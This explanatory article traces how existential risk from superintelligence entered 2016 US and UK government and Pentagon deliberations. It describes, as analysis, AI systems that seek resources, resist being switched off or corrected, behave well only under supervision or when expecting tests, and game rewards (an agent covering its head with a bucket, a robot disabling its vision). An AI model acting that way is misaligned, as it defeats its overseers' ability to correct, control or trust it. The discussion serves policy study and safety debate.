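# Existential risk from superintelligence as a national security question: the 2016 debate and what followed

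## What is the risk, and why would a defence ministry care?

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the idea for about half a century before it began to appear in government papers and military journals around 2016. Some writers there wanted states to treat it as seriously as nuclear war, but most official bodies thought it too distant to shape policy.

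### Terms

Much of the vocabulary appears in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council. The report uses "Narrow AI" for systems that address specific applications, such as translation, image recognition or strategic games. A narrow system can be excellent at its task and useless at everything else. The report uses "General AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could learn an unfamiliar office job one week and help plan a laboratory experiment the next.

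Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it exceeds people at only one task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

An intelligence explosion is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence quickly. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

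Bostrom later put the idea as a fraction, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the 2014 book, describes:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system improves can be modelled as optimization power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. Whether growth then accelerates out of control depends on recalcitrance. If every improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress can stay gradual even when the system does most of the work.

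The definition of existential risk predates the book and comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which reserved the term for outcomes that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified. On Bostrom's account, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, and neither would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

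### AI as it stood in 2016

The excitement of 2016 was about deep learning, a method in which many layers of simple computing units adjust their settings until the output fits a large set of examples. The underlying technology was decades old. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study written for the Pentagon by JASON, an independent panel of scientists, dates the change to around 2010, when fast graphics processors and very large labelled data sets for training became available. Progress then surprised even specialists. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best program's error rate on one popular image-recognition test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

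In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go, although many people had assumed that playing at that level needed something like general intelligence. The White House report described "a broad chasm" between narrow systems and general ones, and JASON's members found no sign that the revolution in deep learning had a counterpart in AGI. They also thought deep learning was weak on qualities that soldiers need from equipment, such as reliability and verifiability. For instance, researchers could make images that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained model would confidently label as a particular object.

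By December 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Working as agents, such models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also did a growing share of the research at the leading AI laboratories, and an intelligence explosion would depend on AI doing this kind of work.

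### The argument for danger

The case for worry does not depend on machines that hate people or wake up. In outline it has four steps:

1. Someone builds a very capable system that pursues a goal, in the thin sense that it selects whatever actions it predicts will bring some outcome about.
2. The goal is not quite what people want.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the system has reason to acquire the first and protect the second.
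4. The system is capable enough that people can no longer correct or stop it.

The best-known compact version of the argument, in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), rests on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine a system's final goals. A superintelligence therefore wouldn't necessarily be benevolent, and could in principle do nothing but count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

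The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with many different goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom's example is a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It could calculate more decimals if it turned more matter and energy into computers, and fewer if people switched it off. A modest goal does not remove the problem, because a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. Such a system might cooperate with people only for as long as cooperation served its goal, so good behaviour under supervision gives only limited reassurance.

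Every step has critics, some more forceful than others. On the first step, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes doubts about whether sufficiently powerful systems are feasible and whether goals are the right way to describe advanced AI. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants that a capable system need not be an agent with goals, but expects people to build agents anyway, because an agent can replace paid labour.

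Few people deny the second step in its weak form. Designers reward a system for something they can measure, and the measure doesn't fully match what they want. One trained agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, learned to put a bucket over its head. The dispute is about how large the mismatch would be. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned (the field's word for having aims that people would not want) but would threaten nobody. Thorstad argues that the alarming examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. When GPT-4o was asked whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

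That exchange is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with bad aims and good judgement would give the same answer. Thorstad partly concedes this in discussing how hard deception would be to detect. The exchange does show that the technology no longer fits the old picture of a machine too literal-minded to grasp what its makers meant, but a system can understand what they meant without acting on it.

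Philosophers have done their most careful work on the third step, which has a gap. Even if power would be useful for most goals, it does not follow that a system will pursue it, still less that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An artificial agent with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. The argument therefore depends on an agent that cares so little about human disempowerment that it would accept it in order to gain power, and Thorstad finds that nobody has shown such agents to be likely.

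Tarsney defends part of the step mathematically, by treating an agent's final goals as if they were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asking whether the agent would more likely than not choose a given means. Seeking power meets that condition under several definitions of power. But in many situations nobody can rank the available options by power without already knowing what the agent wants, and there the theory predicts nothing. Its predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the argument applies only weakly to a modest system with modest opportunities, and most strongly to the case that worried Bostrom. However, Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and is unsure whether training undesirable tendencies out of AI will be hard.

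The fourth step assumes a fast rise, since a slow one would give people time to notice mistakes and repair them. Brundage collects three objections from early responses to the book. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress, which weakens the idea that more effort brings an explosion. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, suggested that rising complexity might stall AI research, though he has since joined the pioneers who voice serious concern about existential risk. A slower rise would not remove the danger, because people could come to depend on systems over decades and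 find them no easier to withdraw.

### Four separate dangers

"The danger of AI" was at least four dangers, each of which could occur without the others. Much of the confusion in 2016 came from treating them as one.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the most familiar risk, and they need nothing like AGI. JASON pointed to the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot for the demilitarised zone that can demand a spoken password and shoot if it does not recognise the reply. If it misheard a lost farmer and killed him, an autonomous weapon would have caused a disaster, but nobody would have used AI maliciously and soldiers could still switch the robot off. JASON blamed part of the confusion between such weapons and AGI on the word "autonomy", which can mean either freedom of will or the ability to follow a complicated set of rules. The sentry has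 only the second kind, which JASON did not consider even a small step towards the first.

People can also use AI to harm others. A criminal gang might use a language model to write thousands of fraudulent emails, each tailored to its victim. The harm would come from the software doing exactly what its users intended, and it would not require a conventional weapon.

Competition over AI could start a war even if superintelligence is impossible. Two rival states might each believe, perhaps wrongly, that the other is about to build it and gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. One of them might then bomb the other's computing centres with conventional missiles. Bostrom described this mechanism for nanotechnology in 2002 as "crisis instability", in which each side has an overriding incentive to strike first.

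The danger in the four-step argument is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a system whose aims differ from theirs. This could begin in a civilian laboratory in a peaceful country. In one of Bostrom's early illustrations, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

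The distinctions matter for policy because a remedy for one danger may not reduce another. For example, a treaty against sentry robots would not restrict civilian laboratories, and better defences against fraud would not make two rivals less afraid of each other.

### A threat without an enemy

A defence ministry has well-worn tools for the first three dangers. Loss of control fits them badly.

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the actor that they would probably lose more than they gain. A state can threaten punishment or make the act look likely to fail, but both methods depend on influencing someone who is deciding whether to act. A laboratory that loses control of its system never chose to do so, and the threat of retaliation adds little for people whose own lives are already at stake. Threatening the system is no more promising if its makers have misunderstood its goals.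 A state can still try to deter people from deciding to build such a system.

In arms control, states agree to limit or ban particular weapons, usually with some means of checking compliance. It works best when the parties agree on what the weapon is and can count it. Software that people might one day be unable to correct does not look like a weapon to its developers, and the computers used to train it are also used to train translation programs.

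American intelligence chiefs assessed AI as they would other threats, by considering what adversaries could do and what they intended. The Next Web (2016) reported that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had warned senators that February that others could increasingly disrupt or deceive AI systems without people being able to tell what had happened. Mediaite's *New Intelligence Report* quotes a warning about "new vulnerabilities to cyberattacks and influence operations". The Future of Life Institute's *U.S. Worldwide Threat Assessment Includes Warnings of Cyber Attacks, Nuclear Weapons* quotes Clapper's successor, Dan Coats, on "new military capabilities for our adversaries". Coats listed accidents only among the possible results of adversaries' use of AI. An analyst looking for an enemy could miss a highly capable system that slips out of control at a friendly laboratory,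 because no hostile government intends the harm.

Security institutions had faced dangers without an enemy before. RAND's *Threats without threateners?* applied its title phrase to climate change, water scarcity and pandemics, which arise mostly from people and states pursuing their own interests without meaning harm. In *The Security Threat That Binds Us*, Schoonover (2021) writes of "actorless" threats and argues that national security agencies must adapt to them, restructuring where necessary. Loss of control over AI also lacks an attacker, but it differs from these cases because a defence ministry may be paying for the technology. In 2016 the Pentagon was already counting on AI for its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead over rival powers.

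## How did the idea travel from academics to governments and militaries?

### Good, Joy and Bostrom

I. J. Good, who set out the reasoning for an intelligence explosion in 1965, had a background in security work. For much of the Second World War he was Alan Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where early computers helped to read German messages. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. In 1962 Good gave the first of the talks on which he based his 1965 paper.

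The first sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) says that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not mean the paper mainly as a warning. He changed his mind late in life. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. This version of the argument was the most relevant to a defence ministry, but it had almost no readers for fifteen years. Good did not read the note aloud at the ceremony, and hardly anyone seems to have known of it until his former assistant gave Barrat a copy after Good's death.

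The 1965 version travelled further. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted it in 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The quotation in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine before the century ended. Vinge's talk on the intelligence explosion came more than twenty years before the White House wrote about the subject, and apparently had no official consequence.

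Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience through *Wired* magazine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces his alarm to a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people growing so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage's author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, but Joy still thought the reasoning had some merit.

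Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves uncontrollably. His main precedent was the atomic bomb. He retold the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, to show how quickly states had lost the chance to avoid an arms race. But he stressed that governments had developed the worst weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Kurzweil (2000) replied that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and had drawn attention because of Joy's credibility.

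Nick Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s, so he did not get the subject from Joy. His 2002 paper on existential risk put AI on the same list as nuclear war and asteroids. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in without knowing it. A genetically engineered disease came fifth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but the ranking let readers who knew nothing about AI compare it with dangers that governments already took seriously.

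### The Oxford survey of 2008

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group founded in 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty. In July 2008 it held a four-day conference where, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), scholars from many disciplines discussed subjects such as nuclear terrorism, pandemics and comets. Participants received a questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

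| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely single cause, but respondents thought it the least likely of these four to kill a million people. The AI figures for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, which suggests that many respondents expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The survey had no question about how likely superintelligence was to exist by 2100, so the 5 per cent could reflect a small chance of a very dangerous technology or a large chance of a fairly safe one.

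Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal, warned of cognitive biases, and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. Their report shows individual answers as dots on a chart but does not state how many people responded. Ronald Bailey's Reason article, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, described a small audience on the opening evening. Bailey disclosed that the Future of Humanity Institute paid his travel expenses and said it had placed no conditions on his reporting.

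The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than other scholars did. Few seem to have worked on AI. A follow-up workshop drew 28 people, many of them from the conference, and only Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence represented an organisation devoted to AI. Later surveys have had similar problems. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* and found that all those discussing AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They also noted that people who complete a survey at a conference may influence one another's answers.

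The figures still appeared in military writing. In 2017 Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College, cited the survey in an essay for War Room, the college's online journal. He correctly reported that respondents had rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. He admitted that the survey was informal but called its respondents experts. Many probably were, but in fields such as astronomy, nuclear security and philosophy. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who studied catastrophes in 2008 took the risk from AI seriously, but very weak evidence about the size of that risk.

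The follow-up workshop on 21 July 2008 also brought together the idea's main academic advocates (Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord) and British civil servants from the Cabinet Office and the environment department. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) shows that AI hardly came up. Bostrom included it in a list of topics from a new book, then talked about biological and nuclear dangers. The workshop's recommendations to government covered subjects such as enriched uranium, biotechnology and climate legislation, but not AI.

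One exchange helps explain why AI would have been hard to fit in. John Tesh of the Cabinet Office described a new national register of risks that covered the next five years. A participant objected that governments had to start preparing now for some of the greatest risks, even though those risks would not arise within fifteen years. Tesh answered that his office could consider longer-term risks. However, the register itself had no obvious place for a danger when nobody could say when it would arise.

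### A book and its famous readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. According to Brundage, earlier work on long-term AI risk had appeared mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books such as Barrat's. *Superintelligence* was clearer and more rigorous than any of these, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Newspapers and websites then published many articles claiming to refute Gates and Musk by pointing to the limits of current AI. Brundage thought such articles often missed the point, because Bostrom accepted that dangerous machines might be decades away and argued that making them safe could take just as long.

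Brundage admired the book but found its last chapters, on strategy, abstract. For example, Bostrom wrote that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, but he said little about how to make competing companies cooperate. A government official would have found a long argument for concern but few specific policies to propose.

Stephen Hawking's warnings began before the book appeared. In May 2014 the *Independent* published an article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a disastrous mistake. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

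Bostrom's influence on Musk is easier to show. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Early in 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of this was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

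### Two open letters

Much of the rest of Musk's money went through the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up in 2014. Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, which mainly produced research, it specialised in bringing researchers together and publicising what they agreed on. It organised two open letters in 2015, which people have confused with each other ever since.

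The research letter appeared in January, after a conference in Puerto Rico. Its signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems would do what people wanted. They did not ask for a ban or a pause, and the letter itself does not mention superintelligence or extinction. An attached list of research priorities covered unemployment, law, computer security and ways of checking that software works as intended. It also discussed loss of control over superintelligent systems, as one long-term subject among many. The mild wording probably helped attract AI researchers who would not have signed a prediction of doom. The Future of Life Institute says in its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2016), that it awarded $7.1 million to 37 research teams.

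The weapons letter, which does not mention superintelligence, followed in July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons to be feasible within years and feared that an arms race would make them cheap and plentiful enough for terrorists and dictators to buy on the black market.

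The two letters are easy to confuse because the same charity organised both, and Hawking and Musk signed both. But anyone who merges them will wrongly believe that thousands of AI researchers asked governments to ban a technology to prevent human extinction. Sullivan made a similar mistake in his essay. As evidence that the risk from superintelligence was credible, he cited the United Nations' interest in preventing destructive AI-related technologies, but the formal talks between governments there were about autonomous weapons.

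### Contacts with official bodies

In 2014 the British government's chief scientific adviser published an annual report on innovation and risk, with a chapter on existential risk by Ord and his Oxford colleague Nick Beckstead. The idea reached the United Nations in October 2015, when Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at its New York headquarters. Georgia's mission and the UN's crime and justice research institute hosted the meeting, a side event during the General Assembly that could not take decisions. It was mainly about security against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the hosts had added AI. The UN institute later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague. The talks may have encouraged this, but the order of events is only circumstantial evidence.

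The Future of Life Institute says in its annual report that the weapons letter contributed to a diplomatic decision in December 2016. That month, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed to set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The letter may have contributed, but the institute was describing its own success to supporters. Other campaigners had been pressing for a ban since 2013, and governments had been discussing the weapons under the treaty since 2014, both before the letter.

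The charity also reports that the White House's 2016 papers on AI cited the letters. The citations show that the drafters knew of the letters, but not that the letters changed their minds. The Pentagon asked JASON about an open letter.

When the White House invited public comments on AI in 2016, the Oxford institute, the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky's organisation, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), all sent submissions. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts. Writing for the Oxford institute, Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting human attempts to interrupt it. Officials could fund work on these topics, whereas his book had given them little they could fund.

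In the same batch of submissions, Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, told the White House that Good had once tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good suggested a million times the value of John Maynard Keynes, but warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the effect might be hugely harmful instead.

### What carried the idea?

The arguments alone did not spread the idea to governments and militaries. Bostrom and his colleagues had worked out much of their case by 2008 and had officials present, but AI did not appear in any of the recommendations.

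Famous people clearly helped the idea reach governments. The White House report attributed recent attention to "pronouncements from some influential industry leaders". When *Wired* asked Barack Obama about superintelligence, he mentioned having spoken to "folks like Elon Musk". Critics of the idea gave a similar account. Stephen Smith wrote to the White House for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. He said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it, and complained that prominent people from other disciplines had reinforced the idea in the media. Smith's account needs some caution because he opposed any curb on AI research and blaming outsiders was a convenient way to dismiss the worry, but Obama had no such motive.

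Fame cannot be the whole explanation. In 2000 Joy had fame, a mass audience and the comparison with the atomic bomb, but no White House consultation on AI followed. Computers at the time did little to make his warning about intelligent robots seem urgent. By contrast, the White House announced its 2016 workshops two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The timing proves little by itself, since officials had many other reasons to study AI, such as its effects on jobs and privacy. Still, Smith thought that successes like AlphaGo's had misled people into believing that AI already had general intelligence. Visible progress probably explains why governments were looking at AI at all, though it does not explain why a report on narrow systems had to deal with superintelligence.

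Organised advocacy filled part of that gap at low cost. The Future of Life Institute spent $2.6 million in 2016, mostly on research grants and only about 7 per cent on outreach. With Hawking and Musk among its signatories, it had little need to buy publicity. It and the Oxford institute contributed more by having research agendas and willing experts available once officials became curious. The book had most of its influence through its readers, above all Musk.

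The idea's route into the armed forces is harder to trace. Sullivan's essay names Hawking and Kurzweil, and repeats Musk's joke about a strawberry-picking robot that would cover the world in strawberry fields. It does not name Bostrom, although he was one of the two people who conducted the survey Sullivan relied on.

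## What did governments conclude in 2016?

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. The same day, according to MIT News, *Wired* published an interview online in which Barack Obama discussed superintelligence. JASON's study for the Pentagon followed in January 2017, based on briefings from the previous summer. All of them had come across the argument that superintelligent machines might end humanity, and none wanted to build policy around it. Their reasons differed, and some of what they wrote about existing systems was more worrying than their conclusions about future ones.

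### The White House process

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in May 2016. Twenty departments and agencies belonged to it. Most were civilian, such as Education, Labor and Transportation, but the members also included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The National Security Council, in the White House, took part as well. The subcommittee's report presents a single agreed view, so readers can't tell what the security agencies argued, if anything.

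Between 24 May and 7 July the White House held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshop closest to the subject of superintelligence, held in Pittsburgh on 28 June, dealt with safety and control. One of the speakers was Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had just published with five colleagues, uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for finding no mess, knock over a vase because going round it would take longer, or try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet. These are small-scale examples of the mismatch that worried Bostrom. The White House report reprinted the list at length, and officials could discuss it without taking any position on superintelligence.

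At the workshop, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended listing all the bad outcomes that might occur and writing a test for each, since nobody could see how the algorithms reached their results. This is sensible advice for a cleaning robot, but the tests would be less effective against a very capable system that behaved well because it expected to be tested. They would also cover only the outcomes that somebody had thought of.

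The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses by the 22 July deadline, from organisations as varied as MIRI, Boeing and the US Chamber of Commerce. Several commenters dismissed superintelligence as speculation. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research would be a mistake at that stage.

The Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. That forecast looked much less reliable ten years later. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". But it said prudence called for some attention to the possibility, and it wanted research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This led MIRI, among the most worried of the organisations that responded, to call the report "very promising".

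### The same-policies argument

The Council held that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. This argument does not depend on when the danger might arrive. It is better than pointing to a distant date, which would not justify the verdict by itself because a danger forty years away may still need work today.

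The reasoning was roughly that any danger from superintelligence would come from systems that people could not predict, secure or control, and that existing systems already had smaller versions of these faults. An agency that learned to test a self-driving car properly, or to protect a hospital's software from intruders, would be building skills it would need for the larger problem. A government that did this work and funded some long-term research could therefore leave the dispute about superintelligence unsettled.

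Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. If one action is best however an uncertain question turns out, people can act without answering the question first. For example, a homeowner who would save money by insulating the roof whether the winter is mild or harsh does not need a weather forecast to decide.

Responses to the White House's own consultation support the argument. Stephen Smith, the sceptic from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up with them. Bostrom disagreed with him about the long-term danger but asked for similar research, on how to oversee and interrupt AI systems.

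The argument works well for measures that are cheap, quick to adopt and useful whether or not superintelligence is a danger. A measure that is useful anyway is worth taking now, and one that is quick to adopt can wait until the danger is clearer. The argument works less well for measures that take years to prepare and that a government would have little reason to adopt unless it took the danger seriously. For these, officials have to compare the preparation time with the warning they expect. If an inspection system would take ten years to negotiate and build, and the first clear sign of danger came three years ahead, a government that waited for the sign would face the danger for seven years without inspections.

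States had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but in October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wrote in its White House report that there was still "no common understanding" of what such weapons were. Some governments confused them with remote-controlled drones. Others wanted to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that nobody had defined. Forerunners of these weapons were already on the market, whereas superintelligence did not exist and many experts thought it never would, so talks on a treaty to control it were unlikely to go faster.

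A treaty would also need a way for each state to verify that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to know how to recognise a forbidden project from outside, and how to tell its computers from those in an ordinary commercial data centre. Researchers would have to develop these methods before negotiators could use them.

Secure facilities present a similar problem. A laboratory must vet its staff and protect its network before it trains a system that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, because it cannot recall a stolen copy. The Council recommended better cybersecurity for AI, which would have helped, but defences that keep out criminals may not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Few laboratories would pay for stronger defences unless they believed they might one day have a system worth stealing.

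Safety research may also take a long time. Andrew Critch of MIRI told the White House that machine-learning researchers had made progress by building things and seeing what happened. He thought this was useful for now but a bad way to approach superintelligence, and he wanted work to begin on a theory that would let people reason about such a machine before switching it on. Nobody knew how long that would take. The Council partly accepted the point by calling for long-term research, but none of its 23 recommendations mentions superintelligence or sets aside money for controlling it.

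Another weakness is that the two sets of policies conflict on some questions, such as whether to speed up AI research. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the Council saw a strong case for spending more. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. Faster progress is good if the fears about superintelligence are groundless, but if they are justified, it gives people less time to learn how to control the result. The choice probably made little practical difference in 2016, because private companies were already driving most of the progress and would have continued without the government's money.

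The Council was therefore right about most of what a government could usefully do in the following year or two, but wrong to conclude that the long-term concern should have little effect on policy. The slow measures would have cost very little to start. A few officials and academics could have begun studying how to verify an agreement on AI for a tiny fraction of the research budget, and almost nothing would have been lost if the danger had turned out to be imaginary.

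### Milestones and the power cord

As a partial answer to the problem of slow preparation, the Council proposed watching for milestones, meaning achievements that would suggest general AI was getting closer. It had little faith in predicted dates and cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss.

Researchers at the workshops gave three kinds of answer when officials asked what such a milestone might be. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and suggested a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several methods. The rest named specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate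 English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

The Council recommended that its subcommittee track these milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to watch progress in other countries, and wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone soon.

Watching for milestones had two gaps as a substitute for preparation. First, the Council did not specify what anyone should do when a milestone arrived. Within a few years language models could translate between many languages and write Russian verse, so at least one of the Council's examples came true, but the recommendations called for no action in response. Second, the plan relied on companies to volunteer information, although the Council itself warned that competition might push commercial laboratories towards secrecy,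 which would make progress harder to follow when it mattered most.

Obama put the same idea more loosely in a conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. They spoke at the White House in August, according to Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*. Scott Dadich, the editor of *Wired*, asked about the fears of Musk and Bostrom. In extracts that the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, Obama first discussed specialised AI. He said someone might use it to make so much money on the New York Stock Exchange that the market crashed, or set a self-teaching program to break into the nuclear codes and launch missiles. His directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". They should worry about hostile states and other groups breaking into computer systems, which he thought was much like existing work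 on cybersecurity.

This remark reads like a president summing up his priorities in conversation, though people have quoted it as a formal order. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* quotes a video version in which it was only "part of" his directive, and in the printed interview he introduces it with "I think". His priorities are still clear enough, and they fit the intelligence chiefs' habit of looking for an adversary behind every threat. By saying "yet", Obama also postponed the worry without calling it foolish.

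Ito replied that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it when the moment came. Pulling the cord would work only if people recognised the moment, the system ran in one place, and nothing had made it difficult to switch off. Bostrom's institute had just told the White House that keeping a system from resisting interruption was an unsolved research problem.

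Obama was more careful in another part of the interview, which MIRI quotes, where he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence. If it was three or five decades away, he expected today's children or grandchildren to see it coming and work out what to do. When Dadich asked about an arms race, Obama said that international norms and ways of verifying them were in their infancy for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular. He wanted the United States to offer restraint in return for restraint, and expected difficulty with Russia, China and Iran. Norms and verification would take longer to develop than any other preparation, but he gave no sign of connecting their early state with his advice to his security team.

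### The Third Offset Strategy

While the White House was consulting the public, the Pentagon was planning to use far more AI as part of its Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses superior technology to make up for an opponent's other strengths, such as a larger army. American planners counted nuclear weapons as the first offset and precision-guided munitions as the second. The third was meant to restore an advantage over "near-peer adversaries", chiefly China and Russia, which had acquired precision weapons of their own.

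Stephen Welby, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, explained the plan to JASON. It had five main elements:

- learning systems for jobs that need reactions faster than a person's
- machines that help people to make decisions
- technology that assists soldiers, especially in combat
- closer cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- networked autonomous weapons that can keep working under cyber and electronic attack

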